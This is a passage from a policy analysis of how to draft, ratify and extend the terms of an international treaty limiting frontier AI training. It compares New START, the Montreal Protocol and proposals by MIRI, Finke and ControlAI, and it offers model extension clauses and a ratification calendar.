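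The Justice Department argued that Congress cannot regulate a president's decision to use a right of withdrawal. No court has held this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *OLC* (2021). The argument is also weaker for extension, which prolongs the country's obligations instead of ending them.

Congress has more control if the president's authority expires on a fixed date. Supporters of an extension must then pass a new law, which opponents only have to block. Congress can also require full legislation before any extension and guarantee a vote by a set date, so that delay alone cannot end the agreement.

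### The democratic objection

Critics of extension without a vote argue that a legislature's approval goes out of date. Every Senate seat came up for election at least once between the Senate's vote on New START in December 2010 and the treaty's extension in 2021. The facts changed too. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials told senators in 2019 that Russia was developing weapons outside the treaty's limits and that China was expanding its arsenal. Senators could question the officials but had no vote on whether the treaty still made sense.

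Clark argued in 1976 that Congress had too often skipped constitutional procedures because it agreed with a president's proposals, and then found those procedures weakened when it disagreed. On this view, legislators should insist on a vote even for an extension they support.

A temporary measure can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. The Congressional Research Service reports that some opponents of keeping New START's limits after 2026 feared a dynamic in which "recurring renewals become expected". An AI agreement rushed through after a serious accident would carry the same risk.

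A legislature can still examine an extension it doesn't vote on. The Senate required annual reports on New START and briefings before and after each meeting of its implementation body, according to NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't*. These requirements applied throughout the treaty's life, including the extension, but gave senators no power to decide whether to extend it.

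### How far the replies go

Defenders of extension clauses answer that the legislature approved the clause. This is convincing for one five-year extension, which has a known end date. But unlimited extensions may keep the agreement in force after everyone who approved it has left office.

They also point out that an extension leaves the duties unchanged. New START supports this argument for a short extension. Most new American weapons were due only in the late 2020s and would replace older ones, so the Congressional Research Service thought that limits lasting until 2026 might not interfere with them. It expected any expansion beyond the limits to come later in the 2030s, when the same limits could have restricted the United States much more. A fixed limit on computing power could likewise affect a few AI companies at first and hundreds once chips became cheaper.

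The third reply is that a country can still withdraw or repeal its implementing law. In a parliamentary system, a majority can usually force the government to do so. In the United States, Congress may need two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto, and repealing the law would not release the country from its international obligations. John Jay, defending the Constitution in 1788, called a treaty "only another name for a bargain" and warned that no nation would accept one that bound it absolutely but bound the United States only as long as Americans saw fit. Waiting up to five years for a fresh vote is tolerable, but the option to withdraw is a poor substitute if no vote is ever held.

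Finally, defenders argue that a small minority should not be able to end a working agreement. The 17 least populous American states have less than 8% of the country's population, but their 34 senators could block a treaty. This is a good reason not to require a two-thirds vote for every extension, but a simple-majority vote would also solve the problem. For a single five-year extension, the case for skipping even that vote is reasonable, since the legislature will have to approve anything that follows. If extensions can continue indefinitely, the minority argument supports regular votes with a lower threshold.

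## Writing the extension clause of an AI agreement

People who propose AI agreements have worked much harder on what to limit than on how long the limits should last. They disagree about whether an agreement needs an end date.

### Duration in the published proposals

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the risks of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) aims to stop anyone from building AI that far outperforms people at most mental work before it is safe. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require monitoring above 10²². The draft has unlimited duration, so it needs no extension clause. A party could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and would have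 to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips during that period.

Under the MIRI draft, an executive council could amend the agreement, and amendments would take effect once all council members agreed to them. According to MIRI's summary, the council would initially, and perhaps permanently, consist of the United States and China. Other parties could recommend amendments but not vote on them. If another country's parliament approved this text, it would be accepting in advance any amendment the United States and China later agreed on, which is a far broader commitment than accepting an extension clause.

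Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, prefers an end date. The proposed agreement would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any party could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

ControlAI, a campaign group, has a target of 20 years. Its plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), starts with national measures to prevent superintelligence, then adds international institutions to keep those measures stable. The plan's executive summary has no terms for extending, amending or leaving a treaty. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), by ControlAI's founder, Miotti, repeats the call for a binding agreement. Negotiators could reach 20 years with one long term or several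 short ones, and legislatures would probably react very differently to the two.

Lawyers would have to rework all these texts before governments could sign them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to a book on superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, acknowledges that its writers are not well versed in international law.

### The Council of Europe convention and the Manchester Compact

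The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the first binding AI treaty in May 2024. The treaty deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limits on computing power. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that it enters into force about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

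The Council of Europe's AI convention has no end date, so it offers no model for an extension clause. It had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May, but because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts towards the five needed for entry into force and not towards the minimum required from member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists no date of entry into force for the EU, which suggests that the convention still lacked the ratifications it needed.

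Britain wants a wider agreement, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to broker during the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, Stanciuc reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). His proposal, the Manchester Compact, covers people's ability to step in and direct AI systems, incident reporting and outside safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The government is prioritising an international agreement over a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

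In early December 2026 the compact was still a proposal. G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). They usually issue political declarations, which need neither ratification nor an extension clause. If the compact takes that form, governments could renew it at any summit, but any of them could drop it.

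### The initial term

A term of two or three years is the easiest for a legislature to accept, but governments would soon have to renew the agreement, and each renewal gives them a chance to demand concessions. Finke also warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could spend the remaining time preparing to expand. With a very short term, the end date is always close enough to make this worthwhile.

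A term of ten years or more avoids frequent renewals but requires legislators to commit for longer in a field that changes quickly. Five years is a reasonable compromise, although the MIRI draft argues that a five-year pause might not be enough to make superintelligence safe.

The initial term needs no second vote, because the legislature approves it directly. But its length affects how convincingly a government can later claim that the legislature consented to an extension in advance. If a government wins approval by calling the agreement a short stopgap, legislators can fairly object if it later extends the agreement for much longer than the original term.

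The treaty should set a calendar date for expiry that is not close to a change of government. A five-year agreement that entered into force in February 2028 would expire in February 2033, weeks after a US presidential inauguration. New START had similar timing, which left President Biden 16 days after taking office to extend it. An expiry date in September would give a new president about eight months to arrange an extension.

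### Who decides

If an agreement has two parties, both must agree to extend it. If it has more, the drafter can require consent from all of them, a majority, or a majority that includes named states.

Requiring unanimity for an extension carries the least risk of a new ratification vote. Each government can block an extension of its country's obligations, so its legislature has less reason to insist on deciding. In 1987, a US Senate committee accepted extension by mutual consent for a wheat agreement. But unanimity also lets any party end the agreement by refusing to extend it, or demand concessions for its support. Finke assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO, which would give 33 governments a veto.

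A majority rule like the one used in 1995 removes that problem, but it lets other countries extend a state's obligations against its will. The US Senate accepted this for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the United States keep its nuclear weapons. Senators would probably be less willing to accept it for limits on leading American AI companies, and might make their consent conditional on a vote on each extension.

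For a large agreement, the best option is probably to require a majority that includes the United States and China. Both would keep a veto, while smaller parties could not block an extension. Finke suggests a similar rule, under which a designated group's agreement would be enough to move to the next phase. Parliaments in the other countries would have more reason to object because their governments could be outvoted, so those countries need a right to leave.

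Naming states also has a drawback, because a country that catches up with the leaders during the initial term would have no veto. The treaty could instead give a veto to any party with a certain share of the world's AI computing capacity, but governments might then dispute the figures just before a vote. For an agreement lasting less than ten years, naming states is simpler.

### How long and how often

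The clause can fix the length of each extension, as START I did, or set a maximum. A maximum suits an AI agreement better because governments may want only one more year to finish negotiating a replacement.

The drafter must also specify whether governments can extend the agreement more than once. New START's wording left this unclear, and so does Finke's proposal to extend by "another 2 years". If only one extension is allowed, any further extension will need full approval, even if negotiators are a few months from finishing a successor agreement. If there is no limit, governments can make a temporary agreement permanent by repeatedly extending it.

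Allowing several short extensions, with a cap on their total length, avoids both problems. A five-year agreement with up to four years of extensions could last no more than nine years. The cap also gives the government its best defence against demands for a new vote, because legislators knew how long the agreement could last when they approved it.

### The last date for a decision

A deadline for deciding on an extension well before expiry gives governments time for domestic steps, such as the 30 days' notice the Dutch parliament receives, and gives companies time to adjust. But if the parties decide a year ahead not to extend, developers have a year to buy chips and prepare large training runs that they could start the day the limits end.

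A strict deadline can also lead to the ratification vote that the clause was meant to avoid. If the parties miss the deadline by a day, they can no longer extend the treaty under the clause and need an amendment, even though the treaty is still in force.

The treaty should therefore require the parties to meet at least nine months before expiry but let them decide on an extension as late as the last day. They should also be able to decide early. The energy clause in the UK–EU trade agreement did not allow this until the two sides reinterpreted it.

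### States that oppose an extension

A treaty can bind states that vote against an extension, let them leave, or let one objector end the agreement for everyone. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, took the third approach after its minimum term. Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for all five powers at the end of 1936.

Binding states that oppose an extension keeps them in the agreement, but it makes legislators more likely to demand a vote of their own, because their government may be unable to stop the extension. If those states can instead leave when the current term ends, a parliament that opposes the extension can press its government to leave. This gives the parliament some of the control that a new vote would have provided, though the US Congress would find it hard to force an unwilling president to withdraw.

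How quickly a state should be able to leave depends on what the notice period is for. Finke chose four months because developers have built a frontier data centre in about that time. If a country outside the agreement started building one, the parties would need to be able to respond before that country caught up. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice so that inspectors can make sure the departing state can no longer build dangerous AI. Few governments would leave on those terms, and a legislature would have good reason to treat each extension as a serious new commitment.

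No wording can make it worthwhile for a state to stay in a treaty. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of ControlAI's plan, argues that states often comply with treaties while it suits them and leave once the balance shifts. A right to leave after losing a vote at least lets a state withdraw without claiming an emergency.

### Why the limits need a separate procedure

The hardest choice for AI is how to keep the limits up to date without turning an extension into an amendment. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI time horizons on its tasks, which are largely software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes in half of its attempts. If that rate continued for five years, time horizons would double nearly 17 times and become about 100,000 times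 as long. An agreement would presumably slow the trend, but limits fixed at signature could still become outdated quickly.

Better training methods would also weaken a limit on computing power. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a system that would have needed about 240 times as many operations five years earlier. Every party could obey the limit and still build systems far more capable than the negotiators meant to allow.

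Governments will therefore want to change the figure when they extend the agreement. If the figure is in the main text, changing it is an amendment, which normally needs the same approval as the original treaty. A legislature that objected only to the new figure could then block the extension too.

A treaty could instead limit what AI systems can do, for example by banning any that can copy themselves without human help. Finke thinks such limits might never need relaxing, but notes that nobody can yet define capability levels in a way that a determined developer could not evade. MIRI would also prefer capability limits, but uses computing power because no one can confidently predict what a system will be able to do before it is trained. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) also recommends a treaty built on a compute threshold. An early agreement will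 probably contain numbers that need updating, so it should include separate powers to extend the agreement and to update the numbers.

### How the Montreal Protocol adjusts its limits

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets governments tighten limits without ratifying each change. Article 2(9) sets out the procedure:

1. The parties base any adjustment on scientific, environmental, technical and economic assessments.
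2. The secretariat sends the proposal to every party at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The depositary notifies the parties, and the adjustment normally binds all of them six months later.

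The parties adopted adjustments on 7 December 1995 that bound every party from 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

This power covers only substances that the protocol already controls. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties used both procedures at their meeting in September 1997. The adjustments were to take effect six months after notification, while the amendment needed at least 20 ratifications to take effect.

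The parties also had to amend the protocol to widen the adjustment power. In 2016 they added a group of gases that heat the atmosphere and allowed future adjustments to the figures used to compare the warming effects of different gases. The UK government's *Kigali Amendment* (2024) contains the new wording. An AI agreement should also require an amendment to widen the adjustment power, because governments that could widen their own power by decision could avoid every limit the legislature had approved.

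Even a bounded power to adjust a treaty can have large effects. The original Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting gases. The parties' adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into an almost complete phase-out by 1996. Legislators approving a similar power over AI should assume that governments will use all of it.

An adjustment may also need further domestic action. In 2006 a US federal appeals court refused to treat a decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol on exemptions for a pesticide as law that American courts could enforce. It thought that letting an international body make such law would raise serious constitutional questions. A new AI limit could likewise bind the United States internationally but not bind American companies until a domestic regulation implemented it.

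### A bounded annex for AI

The main text of an AI agreement could ban training runs above a limit in an annex, and a separate article could let the parties change that limit within a range. For example:

> The Parties may set the training limit in Annex A at any figure from 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. They may not use this power to restrict an activity that Annex A does not cover, or to extend this Agreement.

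The range is in absolute figures because, if the clause allowed any tenfold change, two changes in a row could move the limit a hundredfold. The second sentence requires an amendment for new kinds of restriction and keeps this power separate from extension.

The range is difficult to set. A tenfold cut from 10²⁴ operations would offset only about two years of the efficiency gains that MIRI describes. To offset five years, governments would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10²¹ operations, less than half the level at which the MIRI draft starts monitoring. On MIRI's figures, 16 advanced AI chips could complete a run of that size in about three days. A range wide enough to allow so low a limit would cover small laboratories that few legislators had expected to restrict.

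MIRI proposes also restricting research into more efficient training, so that the limit goes out of date more slowly. This makes the agreement more intrusive and probably harder to approve in the first place. A moderate range is more realistic, even though governments would have to return to their legislatures once they reached its end.

The procedure also has to be faster than Montreal's, which normally takes at least a year from proposal to effect. At METR's rate, time horizons would grow about tenfold in a year. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change thresholds immediately if a delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. The draft is unclear about ordinary changes. In one article the technical body "proposes" them, while in another it "may change" definitions subject to a veto. A final treaty would need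 to specify whether a change takes effect if nobody objects.

Governments can negotiate an extension and a new limit together, but they should adopt them as two decisions under two articles. The extension would then be more likely to stay in force if a court or legislature rejected the new limit.

### A model clause for two parties

This clause assumes that the agreement enters into force on 1 October 2028:

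> 1. This Agreement expires on 30 September 2033 unless the Parties extend it under this Article.
> 2. While this Agreement is in force, the two governments may extend it by exchange of notes, more than once, for up to two years at a time. No extension may run past 30 September 2037.
> 3. An extension continues the obligations in force on the day it begins and changes none of them.
> 4. An extension takes effect on the date of the second note, unless either government states in its note that it must first complete internal procedures. In that case, the extension takes effect when that government gives notice that it has completed them, which it must do before this Agreement expires.

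Each phrase has a purpose:

- **"unless the Parties extend it"** lets them apply the article without rewriting the date, so the extension looks less like an amendment.
- **"While this Agreement is in force"** allows an early decision and rules out reviving the agreement after it has expired.
- **"the two governments"** makes clear that the treaty does not itself require a legislative vote.
- **"by exchange of notes"** gives them a quick procedure that leaves a written record.
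- **"more than once, for up to two years at a time"** settles whether they can use the power again and allows shorter extensions.
- **"No extension may run past 30 September 2037"** tells legislators that they are approving nine years at most.
- **"the obligations in force on the day it begins"** carries over any earlier change to the annex.
- **"changes none of them"** prevents the governments from adding new limits to an extension.
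- **"unless either government states"** adapts the "internal procedures" formula from the New START notes. A government that needs no vote can act at once, while one that does can obtain it.
- **"before this Agreement expires"** prevents a gap in the obligations but puts pressure on the slower government to start early.

The clause cannot remove a vote that domestic law requires. If Russia were a party and the agreement covered arms control, its parliament would still have to pass a law.

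### A model clause for many parties

A larger agreement needs a voting rule and a way out for states that lose the vote:

> 1. This Agreement expires on 30 September 2033 unless the Conference of the Parties extends it.
> 2. The Conference may extend this Agreement by decision, more than once, for up to two years at a time. No extension may run past 30 September 2037.
> 3. The Conference shall meet to consider an extension at least nine months before this Agreement is due to expire. It may adopt one at any time before the expiry date.
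> 4. A decision to extend requires the votes of two-thirds of all Parties, including China and the United States. It may not change any other provision of this Agreement or its annexes.
> 5. The decision binds every Party on adoption. A Party that did not vote for it may withdraw by giving notice within 60 days. The withdrawal takes effect four months after the notice or on the previous expiry date, whichever is later.

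The first two paragraphs follow the two-party version, with one important change:

- **"by decision"** avoids a new agreement that states might have to ratify.
- **"shall meet"** obliges the parties to consider the question but does not oblige them to extend.
- **"at any time before the expiry date"** keeps the power available if the meeting ends without agreement.
- **"two-thirds of all Parties"** prevents a small meeting from binding everyone, although absences count against an extension.
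- **"including China and the United States"** gives both a veto.
- **"may not change any other provision"** keeps the decision within what legislatures approved.
- **"binds every Party on adoption"** leaves no later stage at which a state could argue that it had yet to ratify.
- **"did not vote for it"** lets absent and abstaining states leave too.
- **"four months after the notice"** follows Finke's estimate. A state that loses a last-minute vote could therefore remain bound for up to six months after the decision.

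The European Union's Council would still need to set a position before the vote, and some national governments would have to consult their parliaments. Nine months should normally be enough for both.

### A clause that would need ratification

The following version looks more flexible but would send most extensions back to legislatures:

> The Parties may agree to replace the date in Article 1 with a later date and to revise the limits in Article 3 as circumstances require. Any such agreement shall enter into force after all Parties have ratified it.

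- **"may agree"** suggests a new agreement and not a decision under the existing one.
- **"replace the date in Article 1"** describes a change to the text, which is an amendment in most systems.
- **"a later date"** has no maximum, so legislators cannot tell how long a commitment they are approving.
- **"revise the limits"** combines extension with new obligations, and **"as circumstances require"** puts no bounds on them.
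- **"after ratification by all Parties"** makes the problem explicit. One slow parliament could hold up the extension for everyone.

Deleting the last sentence would not be enough, because the US Senate could still say that it had never consented to an unknown limit for an unknown period.

### An agreement of indefinite length

An agreement with no end date never needs to be extended. If negotiators care only about preventing a second vote, they should choose MIRI's unlimited duration over either model clause. The agreement would continue by default, so 34 US senators could not end it by withholding consent.

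The difficulty is winning the first vote. Under the model clauses, a legislature accepts nine years at most before it has to approve something new, whereas an indefinite agreement may keep limits in place long after the danger has passed. One objection to the MIRI draft is that it has no exit plan. A participant in an online discussion, *New report*, replied that the draft creates a body to decide how the rules should change. It does, but either the United States or China could block any relaxation, so one of them could keep the limits in place because it benefited from them.

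An indefinite agreement also depends more on its withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if a treaty has no terms on ending or leaving it, a party generally cannot withdraw unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 allows a party to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. Finke suggests Article 62 might apply if an outside country gained a realistic chance of overtaking the parties. That argument would probably fail, because negotiators already discuss that risk.

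An agreement with no end date can still end if a party withdraws. The United States left two such treaties, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. Even so, each lasted about 30 years, twice as long as New START's terms allowed.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty combined the two approaches. It ran for 25 years, and the parties then decided whether to make it permanent. An AI agreement could do the same after five years, but when legislatures first approved it, they would have to give governments the power to make it permanent before seeing it work. Most legislatures would probably want a separate vote on making it permanent. For a first AI agreement, a fixed term with capped extensions is easier to approve, and governments can propose a permanent treaty later if the limits work.

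## Securing consent to future extensions at the first ratification

An extension clause sets the procedure between the parties, but each government still needs domestic authority to use it. The best time to get that authority is the first ratification, when legislators are considering the clause and the government can tell them in writing what their approval will cover.

A hypothetical agreement illustrates the work involved. In it, the United States, China, Britain and the EU agree to limit large AI training runs by companies. It enters into force on 1 January 2029 and expires on 31 December 2033 unless extended. Under Article 12, a council of the four parties may unanimously extend it for successive periods of up to five years. The agreement excludes military systems, so the EU joins without its member states. The US president sends it to the Senate as a treaty, and Congress passes a separate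 act to enforce the limits on companies.

Article 12 has no overall cap on extensions, so legislatures that approve it accept a commitment with no final date. This makes their consent harder to win and easier to dispute later than consent to a capped clause.

### The approval file

Each government should prepare its documents for the legislature as a single file, because anyone who challenges an extension in 2033 will look for differences between them. Three documents in the American file deal with extension.

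The first is the president's transmittal letter, which goes to the Senate with the treaty. It should state that the executive could agree to extensions of up to five years at a time without another vote. For New START, the executive made a similar statement in one sentence of a long technical analysis. Senators would find it harder to claim that they had missed a sentence in the letter.

Presidents can also use these communications to give up the power. The Southeast Asia defence treaty of 1954 let its parties add members and territory by unanimous agreement, but President Eisenhower told the Senate that each addition would need its consent.

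The second document, the article-by-article analysis, should explain that an extension continues the existing limits and that repeated extensions could keep the agreement in force indefinitely. It should also list what would need a new vote, such as a single extension of more than five years or any change to the obligations. In 2010 the Senate reaffirmed its position that a president must interpret a treaty as the president and the Senate both understood it at the time of consent. A clear analysis would therefore be evidence for a president who stayed within Article 12 and against one who exceeded it.

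The third is an understanding, a statement in the Senate's resolution of how the United States reads the treaty. Under the New START resolution in the Congressional Record, the Senate's understandings had to go into the instrument of ratification, which the United States handed to Russia. An understanding on Article 12 would therefore inform the other parties as well as later presidents. It could read:

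> It is the understanding of the United States that a decision under Article 12 that extends this Agreement by no more than five years, and makes no other change to it, does not require the further advice and consent of the Senate.

Senators may find it unusual to be asked to consent to future extensions in advance. All three understandings on New START instead reserved a Senate vote on particular later changes, such as new limits on missile defence.

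Supporters need a simple majority to add the understanding and two-thirds to pass the whole resolution. If they propose the understanding and lose, opponents can argue that the Senate considered advance consent and refused it. The president would then be worse off than if the administration had relied on the letter and analysis alone, so the administration should count votes before asking for the understanding.

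The other three parties need matching sentences:

- In China, the Standing Committee's decision to ratify could authorise the State Council to agree to extensions under Article 12.
- In Britain, the government could explain, in the memorandum it lays before Parliament with the agreement, that a decision under Article 12 applies the agreement and does not amend it.
- In the EU, the ministers' decision to conclude the agreement could authorise the European Commission to approve extensions of up to five years.

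EU ministers may prefer to decide on each extension. The Grains Trade Convention of 1995 lets a council of its members extend it by up to two years at a time. After nearly 30 years of routine extensions, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) still asked ministers to approve the Commission's vote.

All four files should describe the same power. If the British memorandum mentioned "an extension" and the American letter mentioned "successive extensions", British opponents of a second extension could say that Parliament had been told of only one.

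### Laws and money that last as long as the agreement

An extension is of little use if the domestic law behind the agreement has lapsed. The simplest solution is to tie the implementing legislation to the agreement:

> This Act has effect for as long as the Agreement, including any extension under Article 12, is in force for the United States.

Britain, China and the EU could use equivalent wording. A legislature that wants its act to have a fixed end date as a safeguard should set that date well after the agreement's. An act that ran until the end of 2039, for example, would cover a full first extension with a year to spare.

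Some American rules need no statute. The executive relied on New START itself to give inspectors their legal privileges and immunities, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, so these lasted as long as the treaty did. But penalties for companies would need an act of Congress.

Money is harder to secure because Congress normally provides it a year at a time. The 2034 budget year starts on 1 October 2033, so Congress would be working on that budget before it knew whether the agreement would continue beyond December. The implementing act can authorise spending for every year the agreement is in force, but Congress still has to provide the funds.

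The Senate could at least require an early warning. Its New START resolution required the president to act if Congress funded the nuclear weapons programme below the level set in a ten-year plan. The president then had to report within 60 days on how to fix the shortfall and whether the treaty still served the national interest. A similar condition could cover the monitoring of AI companies.

Contracts can force a decision before the treaty's deadline. In mid-May 1999 the US Defense Department told contractors in Russia to expect to stop work on 17 June, when the agreement covering their projects would expire. Its contracting arrangements required 30 days' notice (Koch, *Cooperative Threat Reduction Negotiations*). With the same notice period, contractors who monitor AI companies would need to be told by 1 December 2033.

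### The calendar for the first extension

The parties should aim to decide by 30 September 2033, which leaves three months for delays. The calendar below runs backwards from expiry and assumes that all four legislatures approved the power to extend. It also assumes that Congress copied the consultation periods for the North American trade agreement.

| Date in 2033 | Party | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | All | The agreement expires if the council has not extended it |
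| 1 December | All | Last day for 30-day notices to contractors |
| 30 September | All | Target date for the council's decision |
| August | China | The State Council approves China's position |
| July | EU | Ministers adopt the EU's position |
| July | Britain | The government informs Parliament before the summer recess |
| 1 June | EU | The Commission proposes a position to ministers |
| 3 April | United States | The administration reports its proposed position to Congress, 180 days before the decision |
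| 31 March | All | First meeting on extension; each party lists in writing the domestic steps it needs |
| 3 January | United States | The administration publishes notice of the review, 270 days before the decision |

The first American step falls 17 days before the presidential inauguration on 20 January, so an outgoing administration would have to open a review that its successor might not want. Congress could avoid this by requiring public notice 180 days before the decision and a report 90 days before it, which would move the two steps to 3 April and 2 July.

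The EU can act faster than the table suggests. For the grains convention, the Commission made its proposal on 9 April 2025 and ministers adopted it on 26 May, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)167* (2025). The members extended the convention on 12 June. Ministers will probably need longer to agree on an AI proposal.

Without advance approval, the parties would need a protocol and would have to finish negotiating it much earlier. The Senate took 223 days to approve New START after President Obama submitted it. At that pace, a protocol would have to reach the Senate by 22 May 2033, four months after the inauguration. The number of votes would also change.

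| Party | With advance approval | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No vote in Congress | Two-thirds of the senators present: 67 if all attend |
| China | Probably no vote in the Standing Committee | A Standing Committee decision |
| Britain | No parliamentary step | No vote required, but 21 sitting days in which either House can object |
| EU | Ministers set a position; Parliament is informed | Ministers' approval and probably a majority in the European Parliament |

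Legislatures that approve future extensions in advance do not need to vote again when one is proposed, but any government can still refuse to extend. If extension requires unanimity, one refusal ends the agreement for all four.

### If the Senate insists on a vote

The Senate could reject the proposed understanding and attach a condition requiring its consent to every extension. This problem would appear early, because the Foreign Relations Committee would publish its draft resolution in 2028, more than five years before the agreement expires, though senators could still add the condition during the floor debate.

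The administration could first offer consultation instead. Under a New START condition, the president had to consult the committee's two leaders at least 15 days before certain meetings of the treaty's joint commission about whether a proposal was really an amendment that needed the Senate's consent. A similar check before an extension would let senators object if a president tried to add new obligations to it. If consultation is not enough, the administration could try to limit the condition to second and later extensions.

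If the full condition survives, the president can accept it or abandon the treaty. A president who accepts it should tell the other three parties before they ratify, since they would be joining an agreement that 34 US senators could end. The council would then have to adopt the extension by about May 2033 to give the Senate as much time as it spent on New START.

### If one parliament is late

The second failure could occur in China if the Standing Committee's 2028 decision left out the sentence on Article 12 and the government later concluded that the committee must approve the extension. If each party lists its domestic steps at the March meeting, the others will learn of this nine months before expiry. The committee meets about every two months, so it could still act in October. If the extension is not on the October agenda, only a December meeting remains, and the parties should prepare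 a fallback.

A parliament can approve an extension late even when nobody opposes it. On 22 October 1985, the US Senate voted 98 to 0 to approve protocols from 1983 that extended the international wheat agreement (Voteview, *99th Congress > Senate > Vote 239*). Earlier wheat extensions had passed just as easily, including one by 94 votes to 0 in 1980, according to Voteview.

Governments can also be late. The United States signed the 1995 grains agreement in June of that year, but President Clinton did not send it to the Senate until April 1997. Clinton (1997) told senators in *Message to the Senate Transmitting the International Grains Agreement, 1995, With Documentation* that the agreement's governing bodies had let the United States continue to take part in the meantime.

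#### How provisional application works

The usual fallback is provisional application. The council would adopt the extension on time, and China would apply it from 1 January 2034 while it waited for the committee. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it or the parties agree. The obligations bind a state while it applies them, but it can stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to join, unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

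The United States and Russia relied on this method for years. Under their 1992 Cooperative Threat Reduction agreement, the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in Russia. Koch recalls that American officials expected to extend the seven-year agreement with a simple exchange of notes. But some of the original terms now conflicted with Russian law, so Russia wanted changes, particularly on taxes, liability and immunity for American staff, and its parliament would have to ratify an extension.

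In late May 1999, about three weeks before the original agreement was due to expire on 17 June, Russian negotiators proposed applying the extension provisionally until both countries had completed their procedures. The United States needed only to sign. The two governments signed the protocol on 15 and 16 June.

Russia took nine years to ratify the extension. In June 2006 the governments signed a second protocol for another seven years, according to the White House's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Agreement with Russia Extended* (2006), although the Russian parliament had not yet approved the first. *Putin moves Duma a step closer to ratifying CTR Umbrella Agreement* (Digges, 2007) reported that President Putin sent the Duma an extension protocol in early 2007.

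The Duma ratified both protocols on 2 July 2008, and Russia notified the United States in August. Washington was slow too, and did not instruct its embassy to deliver the final American note until 24 December, according to the State Department cable *Entry Into Force Note for Protocols to U.S.-Russia CTR Umbrella Agreement* (2008). Both protocols entered into force when the embassy delivered the note.

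Provisional application saved a programme that both governments valued, but it weakened parliamentary control. By the time the Duma voted, the first extension had already run its full seven years, so a rejection could not have undone it.

#### Limits on provisional application

Provisional application does not give a government new powers at home. A US president can normally apply a treaty provisionally only as far as existing statutes and the president's own powers allow. EU ministers can authorise provisional application when they approve the signing of an agreement. In Britain, the 2010 Act restricts ratification but not provisional application, though ministers still cannot change domestic law without Parliament. Some constitutions restrict provisional application more tightly.

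It would also be harder to sustain for AI limits than it was for threat reduction. Russia received money and jobs under the 1992 agreement, whereas AI companies would lose money by obeying the limits. They would have good reason to ask a court whether a limit still applied if the legislature had not approved its extension.

The parties should therefore agree in advance how long provisional application can last. They could add this to Article 12, so that legislatures approve it in 2028:

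> A Party that has not completed its internal procedures when an extension begins shall apply the extension provisionally for up to one year, as far as its law allows.

This would give China until 31 December 2034. The last phrase is necessary, but it leaves the other parties unsure what a late party will do. Each party should therefore list, when it ratifies, the articles it can apply provisionally. The United States and Russia made such a list for New START, covering the period before the treaty entered into force. Their list included the ban on interfering with each other's monitoring satellites, but not the article on inspections.

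### If the domestic statute expires first

If Congress passes the implementing act on 1 October 2028 with a five-year term, the act will expire on 30 September 2033, three months before the agreement does. Even if the council extended the agreement that day, American companies could exceed the training limit from 1 October without breaking US law. The United States would still be bound internationally, and the other parties could accuse it of a breach.

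Officials can catch this mistake in 2028 by comparing the two end dates before Congress votes. It usually happens because a term runs from the day an act passes instead of the day the agreement enters into force. If nobody notices it then, someone should catch it no later than when the administration prepares for the March 2033 meeting.

Congress would have to correct it with another act, which in practice usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. Supporters could add the correction to the annual defence act, which Congress often passes in December. The December 2033 act would come too late, so they would need to use the December 2032 act. Provisional application would not help, because it cannot replace an expired statute.

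### Does asking for the power make the first vote harder?

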